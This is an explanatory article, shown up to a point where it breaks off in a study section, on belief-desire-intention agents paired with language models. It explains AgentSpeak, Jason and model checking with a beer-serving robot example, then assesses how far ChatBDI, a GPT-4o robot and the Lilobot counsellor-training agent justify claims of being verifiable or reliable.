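# BDI agents that use language models: what the model does in each system, and what the authors claim about verification

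## How a BDI agent works and what it means to verify one

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by consulting three explicit records: its beliefs (statements it currently treats as true), its desires (goals it has to reach) and its intentions (plans it has already committed to). The philosopher Michael Bratman described human practical reasoning in these terms in the 1980s. Programmers adapted the idea for software that must act for long periods in changing surroundings, often without an operator. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues trace the family of BDI programming languages back to the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, and mention uses in a Mars rover, Earth-orbiting satellites and robot arms that process nuclear waste.

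A BDI agent's decision-making is separate from its sensors and motors, and discrete enough that another program can search through the decisions the agent might make. The possibility of proving things about those decisions is one reason to use BDI agents where mistakes have serious consequences. Since 2023, researchers have combined BDI agents with large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and have often described the combined systems as reliable, explainable or verifiable. How far these descriptions are justified depends on how the agent runs without a language model and on exactly what a proof about it establishes.

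### Beliefs, plans and the reasoning cycle

In a BDI agent, beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures. A belief is an entry in the belief base, which stores the statements the agent currently treats as true and may be incomplete or wrong. A desire, which programmers mostly call a goal, is a state of affairs the agent has to bring about. An intention is a goal for which the agent has already selected a plan. So "the robot believes the fridge is empty" means that this statement is in the robot's belief base or follows from its contents by the robot's own rules.

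The most used language for writing such agents is AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996. Jason, an open-source program by Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini, interprets an extended version of it. An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a plan library, the set of plans the agent can choose from. Every plan has three parts:

```
trigger : context condition <- body.
```

The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or goal. A plus sign marks an addition and an exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve, so `+!g` means that the agent has just adopted the goal g. The context condition lists the beliefs the agent must hold or lack to use the plan. The body is a sequence of steps, which can be actions in the world, changes to the belief base, or new goals that trigger other plans.

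An interpreter such as Jason runs these programs in a repeating cycle. It first collects messages from other agents and percepts, which are statements from the sensors about the surroundings. Then it updates the belief base. According to lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, Jason by default adds every percept missing from the belief base, removes every belief that is no longer among the percepts, and raises an event for each change. The interpreter next takes one event and searches the plan library for plans whose trigger matches it and whose context condition holds. If several qualify, it commonly takes the one the programmer wrote first. It adds the body of that plan to the agent's intentions, executes a single step of one intention, and starts the cycle again.

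Because the agent executes a plan one step at a time, new percepts can arrive between steps. By the time the agent finishes, it may no longer hold the beliefs that justified choosing the plan.

### The domestic robot

The standard teaching example for the Jason language is a household robot that serves beer. It is the complete program in the textbook's chapter on the language, and Jason's *Examples and Exercises* page lists it again for several later chapters. In the book's description, which the software developer yan-elena reproduces in *Domestic robot example*, the robot takes requests from its owner, fetches a bottle from the fridge, orders more from the supermarket when needed, and obeys a daily consumption limit that the Department of Health has hard-wired into it.

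The original program has three plans for getting a beer to the owner, according to an exercise sheet from the University of Freiburg. A simplified robot with two plans shows the mechanism just as well:

```
+!has(owner,beer) : not limit_passed <- bring(beer).
+!has(owner,beer) : limit_passed     <- refuse(beer).
```

When the owner asks for a beer, the request reaches the robot as the goal `has(owner,beer)`, which matches the triggers of both plans. Their context conditions determine which one applies, so the robot uses the refusal plan if `limit_passed` is in the belief base and the beer plan otherwise. One of the two conditions always holds, so the robot always has an applicable plan. An agent without one does nothing about the goal. In the Freiburg sheet, students repair this fault in the original robot, whose owner would otherwise wait for the beer forever.

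The Department of Health would presumably like to be sure of the following property: whenever the robot believes the limit is passed, it does not bring beer. In temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, with a further operator for belief, the property reads:

```
□ ( B(robot, limit_passed) → ¬ Does(robot, bring(beer)) )
```

The box means "at every moment of the run". `B(robot, limit_passed)` is true when the robot holds that belief, and `Does(robot, bring(beer))` is true in the cycle when the robot executes that action. The arrow means "if … then", and the hooked sign means "not".

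### How a model checker establishes the property

One could test the robot by setting the limit, asking for a beer and watching what happens. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares testing with two alternatives, theorem proving and model checking. Testing is fast but examines only some runs. Theorem proving covers every run but usually needs an expert and a good deal of labour. Model checking also covers every run, and does so automatically by searching all the program's possible states, though this takes computing time and memory. The checker looks for a run that violates the property. For the robot, that would be a run in which it brings a beer while `limit_passed` is in its belief base. Such a run shows the programmer what went wrong. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for all runs.

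But the robot's behaviour depends on inputs about its owner, the fridge and the number of empty bottles, which a model checker doesn't have. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) work out from the agent's program which percepts and messages could ever come in, and have the model checker supply every possible combination of these whenever the agent looks for input. The search covers everything the agent could register, plausible or not, so it needs no theory of how the world behaves. One alternative is to check the robot inside a detailed simulation of the household, but the proof would then depend on the simulation's assumptions, which a user might never discover.

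The beer robot has two inputs, the owner's request and the belief about the limit. Each can be present or absent in any given cycle. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the robot deals with a request in the cycle in which it arrives. Then there are four cases:

| Request arrives | `limit_passed` perceived | Plan that applies | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | none | none |
| no | yes | none | none |
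| yes | no | beer plan | `bring(beer)` |
| yes | yes | refusal plan | `refuse(beer)` |

All four cases are possible again in the next cycle, and after ten cycles there are more than a million different input histories. The checker can cover them all by examining eight transitions, because between cycles this robot can differ only in whether `limit_passed` is in its belief base. That gives two states, each with four possible inputs. After those eight transitions, every continuation leads to a state that the checker has already examined, so it backtracks and eventually stops. In none of the eight does the robot bring beer while believing the limit is passed, so the property holds for runs of any length.

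With so small a program a careful reader could reach the same verdict unaided. Now let the beer plan have two steps:

```
+!has(owner,beer) : not limit_passed <- fetch(beer); hand_over(beer).
```

The corresponding property is that the robot never hands over a beer while it believes the limit is passed, and this version violates it. In one history that the checker tries, the robot receives this belief one cycle after the request comes in. By then it has selected the beer plan and fetched the bottle, and it hands the bottle over anyway because the interpreter tests the context condition only when it selects the plan. A tester who always set the limit before asking for a beer would never see this violation. The repair is to check the belief again just before the last step.

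### Choices given beliefs

The successful check proves that if the robot believes the limit is passed, it chooses not to bring beer. The proof does not depend on whether the limit really is passed. The usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues explicitly replace it with the property that the agent never believes that something bad happens, or in other words never deliberately takes an option that it believes to be unsafe. They write that the guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

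Suppose the device that counts the owner's beers misses two bottles. The robot doesn't acquire the belief `limit_passed` and brings a beer too many, but the property still holds. The programmer's condition `not limit_passed` makes this slightly worse, because it checks only that the belief is absent from the belief base, which is weaker than having evidence that the owner is still under the limit. If the counter breaks down and reports nothing, the robot will keep bringing beer however much the owner has drunk. If the counter reports the limit too early, the robot will refuse beer to an owner who is still under the limit, and the property will hold in that case too.

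Proving a claim about the world requires additional assumptions about the world, which the method makes explicit. The 2018 paper gives the example of a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude from this that the robot will find the person, the researchers had to assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two share a square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the person stays put. With all three assumptions, an automatic logic prover derived the conclusion. Without the last one, the proof fails because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. When the researchers added a second robot to lift the rubble, they also had to assume that messages from the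 searcher always reach the lifter.

For the beer robot, the missing assumption is that whenever the owner has exceeded the limit, the robot believes so. With this assumption, it follows that the robot never brings a beer to an owner who is over the limit. The model checker cannot justify the assumption, so someone still has to do that by testing the counter or by some other means.

The weak point is often the step that turns raw data into beliefs. Dennis and colleagues also checked the control program of a group of satellites, in which a separate component converts readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "a thruster is broken". The agent reasons only with these statements. In ChatBDI, a system that translates between users and agents, a language model does a comparable job with sentences. Whether a proof about the agent remains useful after adding such a model depends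 on the design.

The proof is also specific to one plan library. Stringer and colleagues want agents to replace actions that have stopped working. They assume that changing the plans generally means verifying the agent again, but they hope to identify cases where this is unnecessary.

### Gwendolen, AJPF and Jason

The rescue robot and the satellites ran on Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and her colleagues developed alongside their verification tools. Its plans have the same three parts as AgentSpeak's, though the context condition is called a "guard". The model checker for Gwendolen is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a special virtual machine that can save a state, return to it and try another choice. Because Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can explore the actual agent code as the interpreter executes it. This removes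 one common worry about model checking, that the engineer verified a simplified model and then shipped something else. AJPF is still in use, and *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) covers both it and the accompanying toolkit for building interpreters.

Properties in AJPF can refer to an agent's beliefs, its goals, which of those goals it has selected a plan for, the action it took, and what is true in its simulated environment. AJPF's action operator is true of an action if that action was the last to change the environment. If this operator replaces `Does` in the beer robot's property, the check fails even for the sound one-step version. After the robot brings the last permitted beer, it receives the belief that the limit is passed, and `bring(beer)` is still the last action until something else changes the environment. The robot has behaved correctly, but the formula no longer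 matches the English sentence. A model checker can't detect this mismatch, so a person has to read the formula to find it.

Exhaustive search is also slow. In 2011 Dennis and colleagues checked a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a five-by-five grid. AJPF took nine hours to go through 23,655 states. An earlier check of the same property, on an AgentSpeak version of the program translated for the model checker Spin, had taken 65 seconds for 333,413 states. Dennis and colleagues attributed the slowness mainly to Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which processes a great many Java instructions for each step of the agent. AJPF's support for several languages was not the main cause, since an earlier check with Java PathFinder, designed for AgentSpeak alone, had taken 18 hours. In other scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents. The running times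 are old, and they noted even then that Java PathFinder was getting faster, but the exponential growth is inherent in the method.

Jason and Gwendolen are different languages with separate interpreters, so a result for one does not automatically carry over to the other, even though their plans look similar. A proof concerns a program as a particular interpreter executes it, and two interpreters may handle events in a different order or interleave the steps of several plans differently. Such details can decide whether a property holds, as the two-step beer plan shows. For the rubbish robots, the researchers first rewrote the AgentSpeak code in Gwendolen, and their paper lists Jason among the languages they still hoped to support. By then they had rebuilt the interpreter of another BDI language, GOAL, on top of their toolkit. They had not proved that the rebuilt version behaves like the original,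 though they did not think such a proof would be insurmountable.

*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, describes an older and more direct way to verify AgentSpeak programs. They defined a restricted variant, AgentSpeak(F), where the F stands for finite, and wrote a translator that turns its programs into input for Spin or Java PathFinder. An ordinary agent's queue of events or messages can grow without limit, and an exhaustive search of such a program might never end. So the programmer has to declare in advance the largest number of beliefs, pending events, unread messages and active plans the agent will ever have. If a run needs more active plans than declared, the verification halts with an error. The variant also excludes nested terms, which Jason programs can contain. Someone who builds a system in Jason can therefore reasonably say that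 methods exist for checking programs of this general kind. To claim a proof for their own system, they would need to have run such a check on its program, or on a translation they can defend.

### Four meanings of "verifiable"

"Verifiable" and "reliable" can refer to results of quite different strength, and papers on BDI agents do not always make clear which they mean. The strongest is a formal proof, in which a model checker or a mathematical argument shows that a stated property holds in every run of the program, under stated assumptions. The one-step beer robot has such a proof.

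A run-time check is a test that the system applies to one output while it is running. For example, a line of code could look up the limit just before the robot lets go of the bottle, and block the action if the limit is passed. Stringer and colleagues propose another check for machines whose hardware wears out, in which a monitor compares an action's result with the result predicted in its description and marks the action as failed if the two differ. Such checks can prevent real harm, but they cover only the outputs they test, and even a thousand passes don't establish what the system will produce next.

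Measured accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. Suppose a program converts the owner's spoken requests into goals and does so correctly for 97 out of 100 test sentences. If those sentences resemble the ones that owners really use, 97% is a fair estimate of future accuracy. However, it does not identify which sentences will fail, and it is not enough on its own to show that a property always holds.

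Inspectability means that a person can read the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Dennis and colleagues value it partly because it lets investigators reconstruct, after an accident or a near miss, what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve. yan-elena has set up the domestic robot to write log files, which a web application turns into a narrative of either the interpreter's technical steps or the agent's beliefs and intentions. Inspectability makes errors easier to find, but a person still has to find them, and the fault in the two-step beer plan is easy to overlook even though the plan is very readable.

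Researchers added language models to BDI agents for two main reasons. First, hand-written plans are rigid. A programmer normally supplies them before the agent runs, and the agent cannot respond to a situation that none of them covers. Second, a BDI agent does not understand ordinary language. A robot whose only trigger is `+!has(owner,beer)` will not respond when its owner says "I could do with a cold one".

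## Translating between users and agents: ChatBDI

One way to get that robot to respond is to put a translator between it and its owner, without changing its program. ChatBDI does this for agents written in Jason. A language model turns the user's sentences into the kind of messages Jason agents already exchange, and turns the agents' messages into sentences. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) outlines the system in two pages. *Let Me Talk to You!*, which the same researchers presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) later that year, contains the full design and the tests.

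### KQML messages

Jason agents write to each other in a variant of the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), a message format from the 1990s. A KQML message has a sender, a receiver, a speech act and a content. The term "speech act" comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who argued that to say something is also to do something. Someone who says "The door is open" is normally informing the hearer, while someone who says "Open the door" is making a request. In conversation, the hearer has to work out which act the speaker means, but in KQML the sender has to label each message with its speech act.

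The content is usually a single formula such as `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`, and the label determines what the receiver does with it:

| Speech act | What the receiving agent does |
|---|---|
| `tell` | adds the content to its belief base and raises an event |
| `achieve` | raises an event for a new goal with this content |
| `askOne` | replies with one belief that matches the content |
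| `askAll` | replies with every belief that matches |
| `askHow` | replies with its plans for the event in the content |
| `tellHow` | adds the plan in the content to its plan library |

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defines effects of this kind precisely for AgentSpeak. Earlier definitions of KQML referred to what the sender and receiver believe and want. Nobody could check whether an arbitrary program complied with them, because most programs contain nothing that clearly counts as a belief. An AgentSpeak agent has beliefs in a definite sense, so Vieira and colleagues could write each speech act as a rule for changing the belief base, the plan library or the queue of events.

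Their rules include two protections for the receiver. Before the interpreter acts on a message, it applies a programmer-supplied function that accepts or discards the message depending on the sender, the speech act and the content. The interpreter also records the source of every belief, so a plan for rescuing a drowning person can require that the agent has seen the person itself, rather than only heard a report from a passer-by.

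Neither protection can detect when a sender has chosen the wrong label. A message with the content `bid(...)` gives the agent a belief about a bid if it arrives as a `tell`, but a goal to bring one about if it arrives as an `achieve`.

### Preparing the agents

ChatBDI adds one Jason agent to the system, an interpreter called ChatBDInt. Before any conversation starts, ChatBDInt uses `tellHow` to send new plans to all the other agents. These plans let an agent report its vocabulary, share its plan library so that a language model can describe it to users, and notify ChatBDInt when it receives a message it can't process. Gatti and colleagues call this step "chattification".

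The vocabulary consists of the agent's current beliefs, the triggers of its plans, and the beliefs in the plans' context conditions. For the two-plan beer robot, it would contain `has(owner,beer)` from the triggers and `limit_passed` from the context conditions. ChatBDInt requests the vocabulary each time a user writes, so it includes any beliefs the agent has gained since the last message.

The new plans arrive as messages, so nobody has to edit the agents' source code. Gatti and colleagues tried this on two existing programs, the domestic robot and an auction, and report making only small technical adjustments, such as adding delays at start-up. In the earlier sketch, however, they had to write two extra plans before an agent in a house-building program could take a user's request. The method is still far more general than that of the nearest comparable system, a robot by Frering and colleagues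 that accepts only one type of command.

ChatBDI leaves the agent's source code unchanged but injects plans that its programmer never wrote into the running agent's plan library. Gatti and colleagues treat this as a security problem and advise that the system's owners approve the injection beforehand. Anyone who had verified a property of the agent with its original plans would also have to show that the added plans do not affect that property. This may well be easy, since the added plans only report on the agent, but the ChatBDI papers include no such argument.

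### One bid from sentence to belief

In the example from the ECAI paper, a user called Giacomo tells an agent called maria about a 255-euro bid for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December.

ChatBDInt first sends the agent maria an `achieve` message that triggers one of the injected plans. She replies with her vocabulary, which includes an earlier bid, `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`.

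Next, a small embedding model converts Giacomo's sentence and each formula in the vocabulary into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Such a model learns to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. ChatBDInt compares the sentence with each formula by the angle between their vectors, for which the standard measure is the cosine distance:

```
distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
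```

The distance is zero if both vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. ChatBDInt keeps the closest formula if its distance is below a fixed threshold. Otherwise, Giacomo reads that his message was not understood, and maria receives nothing. Here the earlier bid should be closest, because it also concerns a flight, a date and two cities.

A language model then picks the speech act. Giacomo is passing on information, so the right choice is `tell`. It would have been one of the ask messages if he had asked whether there was such a bid, and `achieve` if he had wanted maria to place one.

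The model still has to produce the content. Its prompt contains Giacomo's sentence and the earlier bid, with instructions to modify the bid to fit the sentence. The earlier bid serves as a template, with the product first, then the month, the day, the two cities and the price. Without it, the model would have to guess how many arguments maria's plans expect, and in which order. If the model succeeds, it outputs `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

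ChatBDInt sends this to maria as a `tell` message in Giacomo's name. Her interpreter adds the bid to her belief base with `giacomo` as its source, raises an event, and looks for a plan. The language model plays no part in these steps. She might compare the bid with others or ignore it, depending entirely on her plans. ChatBDI leaves the Jason reasoning cycle unchanged, which Gatti and colleagues name as a difference from NatBDI, whose designers changed the cycle.

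Translating an agent's message for a user is simpler, because the message's speech act already has a label and programmers tend to choose ordinary words for their predicates. When maria sends Giacomo a message, ChatBDInt passes it to the language model, which writes a sentence for the chat window.

Gatti and colleagues show one complete run with the auction program. The human user reads the other participants' bids as sentences, places two bids of his own and wins with the second. The auctioneer treats him like any other bidder. A single run shows that the pipeline can work from end to end, but not how often it works.

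The message goes out in Giacomo's name, so maria's belief base does not record that a language model wrote it. A programmer who wanted the agent to be more cautious would have to know which senders are people. The programmer could then make the acceptance function reject `achieve` messages from them, or add a context condition that requires a second source before the agent spends money.

### Wrong matches and the threshold

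In their first paper, Gatti and colleagues warned that translations "may be wrong or inaccurate" and that the system would need fail-safe mechanisms. The full version has two such mechanisms, the distance threshold and the injected plan for messages an agent can't process.

The threshold is a run-time check on the user's sentence. If Giacomo asks maria for a pancake recipe, no formula in her vocabulary should be close enough, and the conversation stops there. But suppose he writes that Bob has withdrawn his bid for the December flight, and maria has no predicate for withdrawals. The closest formula is still a bid for a flight, and it is probably close enough for the sentence to pass, because the vectors capture what a sentence is about much better than whether it affirms or denies something. The language model then receives a bid as its template and may well produce a message saying that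 Bob has made one.

The threshold has no effect after the matching step. If the language model swaps Paris and Athens, or labels a question as a statement, ChatBDInt sends the result anyway. The failure plan doesn't help either, because maria can process a false bid as easily as a true one. Neither maria nor Giacomo gets any sign of the error.

A stricter threshold would reject some wrong matches, but also some correct sentences that are worded unusually. Finding a good threshold would require test sentences that have no correct translation, and the ECAI tests contained none.

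Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, did include such sentences in a similar task: translating goals for testing video games into PDDL, the standard input language for automatic planning programs. Of their 90 goals, 45 could not be expressed in the vocabulary of the relevant game or planning problem, so the models should have declined to translate them. With an early version of the prompt, the models invented formal goals for many of these. After the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, each of the six models still produced a formal goal for between two and four of the 45.

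### The ECAI tests

To test the translation from sentences to messages, Gatti and colleagues wrote between 20 and 30 sentences for each of ten domains, among them the domestic robot, banking, cooking and ticket sales. Each sentence came with its correct speech act and content. They ran everything on a 2021 laptop, with models small enough to fit on it, and scored the three steps separately:

| Step | Average | Best model |
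|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest formula | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Choosing the speech act | 63.6% | above 90% |
| Writing the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Speech act and content both right | 17.5% | not reported |

The averages cover all the models tested and, for the language models, six temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). A developer would choose a good model and probably a low temperature, so the right-hand column is closer than the averages to what a user would experience. The trial counts can also mislead. Gatti and colleagues report 3,435 sentences for the first step and about 96,000 items for the second, but the ten domains contain only 229 different sentences. The first figure is exactly fifteen times 229, so it evidently counts repeated runs.

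Most mistakes in choosing the speech act came from questions phrased as statements and from commands that ask for information. In one example, the user's sentence contained the word "tell" but called for an ask message. The owner who "could do with a cold one" similarly phrases a request as a statement.

The figure for content depends heavily on the scoring, which required an exact match except for some differences, such as variable names. Wrong capitals and quotation marks counted as errors. Gatti and colleagues point out that simple post-processing could fix many of these, so a more polished system would score above 25.2%, though they don't report how far above.

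However, these slips change a message's meaning, because AgentSpeak treats a word with a capital initial as a variable. `bid(flight, december, 15, Paris, Athens, 255)` therefore describes a bid for a flight between two unspecified cities, and without the post-processing the agent would receive it in that form. The output also had other errors, including wrong predicates and missing constants, and Gatti and colleagues say some would be hard to spot. On average it was 15 character edits away from the correct answer, which suggests more than a few stray capitals. The scoring may also have been too lenient, because it masked numbers. If this means that any number could stand in for any other, a bid of 225 euros would have been marked correct when the right answer was 255.

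The 17.5% for both parts together does not account for failures of the first step, because the language model was given formulas with the correct predicate when it wrote the content. If those failures were independent of the others, all three steps would succeed for about 14.5% of sentences (0.829 × 0.175). The same rough calculation with the best model at each step gives about 35% (0.873 × 0.90 × 0.45). Both estimates are based on results from the strict scoring.

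The tests covered `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll`, but not `achieve`, which gives an agent a goal and so is the most direct way for a user to make it do something. ChatBDI does use `achieve`. In the first paper, a user asks an agent to build a house, and the agent starts an auction among building companies. A mistaken ask message returns the wrong information and a false `tell` leaves a false belief, but a mistaken `achieve` can start a whole plan that the user never wanted. Gatti and colleagues also did not test the translation from messages back into sentences.

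Larger models would probably do much better. The six that Balyo and colleagues tested, all commercial models from 2025, gave correct answers for 92 to 96% of the goals, and only one answer had invalid syntax. These results are not directly comparable with ChatBDI's, because Balyo and colleagues gave their models a full description of the domain and a list of its objects. An expert also reviewed every answer that differed from the reference and accepted those with the right meaning, and half of the score came from recognising goals that could not be expressed. Still, the gap is so wide that small models and strict scoring probably explain much of ChatBDI's result. ChatBDI keeps the translation in a separate component, so a developer can replace the model without changing the agents.

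A larger model might also be faster than the laptop setup. The laptop took about eleven seconds on average to choose a speech act and write the content, a delay that bidders would notice in a quick auction.

### What the authors claim

Gatti and colleagues argue that the matching step ties the language model to the agent's own beliefs, plans and triggers, "ensuring coherence with the agent's logic and behavior". The template does make it more likely that the agent receives a message it can use, and the agent then acts according to its own plans. But the template is only part of a prompt, and the model can depart from it, as the wrong predicates in the tests show. A message can also fit the agent's logic while misreporting what the user said. For example, if Giacomo reports a withdrawal but maria receives a bid, her behaviour is still coherent with her beliefs.

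In the same paper, Gatti and colleagues give a more cautious assessment in a table comparing five kinds of conversational partner. For a BDI agent with a language model, they write that the agent's intent may be distorted, with "no control guarantee", that the user's sentences may be mistranslated, and that coherence over several turns is fragile. They rate only the pure BDI agent, to which the user would have to write in KQML, as "always correct" for understanding. They say that these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. They add that an older system with a chatbot trained for one domain, such as the allocation of hospital beds, is more reliable in that domain, and that ChatBDI gives up some control in exchange for generality. In the first paper, they suggested that conventional chatbot software might be preferable for the translation in high-security environments.

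A second claim is that ChatBDI makes systems of agents more transparent. Developers can follow the agents' conversations in ordinary language, and a bidder in the auction can see what the others have offered. This is convenient, especially for people who don't read KQML. But they are reading the language model's translation of the messages, and without tests of that direction, we don't know how accurate it is. A developer who relied on the chat alone might search for a fault in an agent's plans when the fault was in the translation. The original messages still exist, and comparing them with the sentences would show whether the translation was wrong.

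Gatti and colleagues plan to formalise the semantics of both translation procedures. Much of this looks feasible. The comparison with the threshold is ordinary code, and one could prove that no message is sent when every formula is too far away. Vieira and colleagues have already given rules for what happens once a message reaches the agent. It is harder to define what makes a translation correct. By definition, the sender of a `tell` message intends the receiver to believe its content, and when the sender is a person, no data structure holds that intention. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by defining messages through their effect on the receiver, but an account of translation has to include the sender.

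In both ChatBDI papers, the BDI agent is the "brain" and the language model is a "language actuator". A mistranslated `tell` can put a false statement into the belief base, so the model influences what the agent believes. But Jason's interpreter updates the beliefs and selects the plan, by the same rules as for a message from any other agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents based on language models, reverses this design. It says that ChatBDI uses a language model as its "reasoning engine" to update the agent's beliefs and select its intentions. If that were right, no result about the interpreter would apply to the agent's decisions. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), a paper on calling language models from another agent language, correctly describes ChatBDI as an interface between users and BDI agents.

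### ChatBDI inside VEsNA

ChatBDI is now part of VEsNA, a framework from the same group that gives Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Gatti (2026), in *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, describes a slightly different translation pipeline, which classifies the speech act before looking for the closest formula in the agent's beliefs, its plans or both. A separate component then fills in the template. Gatti notes that this component is "currently an LLM", which leaves room for a more predictable replacement. Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2026), in *Integrating Virtual Reality, Chatbots, and BDI Agents*, also treat language models as an optional part of VEsNA's chat function. Gatti mentions an evaluation of the pipeline but gives no new accuracy figures.

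In VEsNA, agents can communicate only if they are in the same room, and the others in the room overhear any message that the sender makes public. If the intended receiver is absent, an agent that overhears a request may carry it out instead. So a mistake in a user's translated message can affect agents the user never addressed if the message is public.

VEsNA also gives agents a "temper", a combination of fixed personality traits and changing moods. Programmers label plans with tempers, and the agent chooses the plan closest to its own temper or makes a weighted random choice. Gatti extended Jason's reasoning cycle to support this. *VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) gives formal rules for an extended AgentSpeak in which personality affects the choice of both plans and intentions. That work does not use ChatBDI, and no language model takes part in the choice. Still, the claim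 that ChatBDI leaves the reasoning cycle unchanged applies only when it is added to ordinary Jason agents, since a VEsNA agent with a temper runs the extended cycle even if its user talks to it through ChatBDI.

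## Translating for robots and conversational agents

ChatBDI has to work with whatever vocabulary an existing Jason program contains. Other researchers have connected a language model to a specific BDI agent whose vocabulary they knew in advance, so they could write the prompt for that agent alone. A known vocabulary also makes it easier to work out the effects of a wrong translation, because the agent can react only to certain messages.

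### A robot with one command

*Integrating Belief-Desire-Intention agents with large language models* (Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger, 2025) describes a system that connects OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to a BDI agent written in Jason. According to *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), the model turns the user's words into commands that the agent can process, and writes replies that explain the robot's behaviour based on the agent's state. The BDI agent decides what the robot does with a command.

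Gatti and colleagues report that the robot accepts only one command, `goto(X, Y)`. They add that its developers wrote the prompt specifically for this domain, that the set of agents is fixed, and that no code is available. `X` and `Y` are presumably map coordinates. If so, GPT-4o only has to recognise that the user wants the robot to move and supply a position, which is a much smaller task than the translation in ChatBDI.

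The model can mistranslate a request even when `goto` is the only command available. If the user says "Don't go into the kitchen", the model should produce no command. But its prompt is about producing `goto` commands, and the kitchen is the most obvious destination in the sentence, so it may produce a command that sends the robot there.

The article's full title calls the interaction "reliable", and Gatti and colleagues write that the system uses BDI agents for "verifiable reasoning". Neither they nor Al Owayyed and colleagues mention any model-checked property or say how many commands the developers tried. In their descriptions, "verifiable" refers to the kind of program that makes the decisions. Like other Jason programs, it could in principle be model checked, but only the developers could do this because the code isn't public. Calling the whole interaction reliable would also require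 measuring the accuracy of the translation.

The explanations raise a separate difficulty. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) describe it in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* for another type of robot, which runs on a behaviour tree, a control program that works through conditions and actions in a fixed order. They point out that when a language model explains such a robot's decision, nothing guarantees that the explanation matches how the tree reached it. Their own program computes explanations instead. In one example, a robot ended a memory exercise because it estimated the user's frustration at 0.8. The program changes that value, works out what the robot would then have done, and reports that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence for the user.

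The same difficulty applies to a BDI robot. GPT-4o may receive an accurate account of the robot's beliefs and still explain a movement by citing a belief that no context condition tested. The user would then hear a false explanation of why the robot moved, even though the robot does hold that belief.

### A simulated child for training counsellors

De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023. Trainees normally practise by role play, with another counsellor as the child. Lilobot is a BDI program that can instead play a child who is bullied at school, in a text chat. The trainee has to lead the conversation through five phases: building rapport, clarifying the child's story, setting a goal, working towards it, and wrapping up. If the trainee departs from this order, for example by suggesting straight away what the child should do, Lilobot may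 leave the chat.

The original version of Lilobot uses conventional chatbot software, Rasa, to sort each message into one of a fixed list of categories called "intents", which are unrelated to a BDI agent's intentions. For example, "How does that make you feel?" belongs to the intent `request_unknown_feeling`, which strengthens the simulated child's belief that the trainee can be trusted. The child's beliefs are linked to its desires and intentions. The program selects a reply based on this state and the message's intent, then picks one of four wordings at random. If Rasa finds no matching intent, Lilobot gives a stock answer for its current desire, such as "I want you to call my school".

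Denga (2025) reports that counsellors at the helpline found Lilobot realistic but complained about repetitive answers and messages that got no reply. The report is in *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, the master's thesis behind the new version. Denga valued the BDI program because it was deterministic, and wanted a language model to make its answers more varied. Al Owayyed and colleagues therefore kept the BDI program and added Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, at three points.

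The language model replaces Rasa for recognising intents. An embedding search, similar to ChatBDI's, compares the trainee's message with over 2,000 labelled examples and adds the closest to the prompt. The model then outputs the best-matching intent or "unknown". Because it doesn't write a formula, it cannot swap arguments or invent a predicate. The BDI program updates the child's state from the intent, as it did with Rasa.

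The model also writes the child's reply. Its prompt contains the trainee's message, a description of the child ("Lilo", aged nine), the child's current goal and the four prepared replies that the BDI program has selected. The model is asked to write something similar in tone and structure. Its reply goes straight to the trainee, and Al Owayyed and colleagues describe no check on whether it keeps the meaning of the prepared replies.

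When the answer is "unknown", the system uses what Al Owayyed and colleagues call the bypass. The model receives a similar prompt without the prepared replies and makes up a suitable response from the child's point of view. In their description, only a recognised intent updates the child's beliefs, so the conversation continues during a bypass but the simulated child's state stays the same. For example, if the trainee says something kind in an unexpected way, Lilo may reply that it feels good to talk to someone, but the belief about trust does not change.

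### Two studies of the helpline agent

In the first study, four people with backgrounds in medicine or computer science judged the model's output. To test intent recognition, the researchers wrote twelve messages containing fourteen intents. The model found all fourteen, Rasa found twelve, and the median human coder found thirteen. The result is good, but the test was very small. The full list has 38 intents, so most never came up. Every message also had at least one correct intent, so the researchers did not test whether the model answers "unknown" when it should. That answer determines whether a message goes to the BDI program or the bypass.

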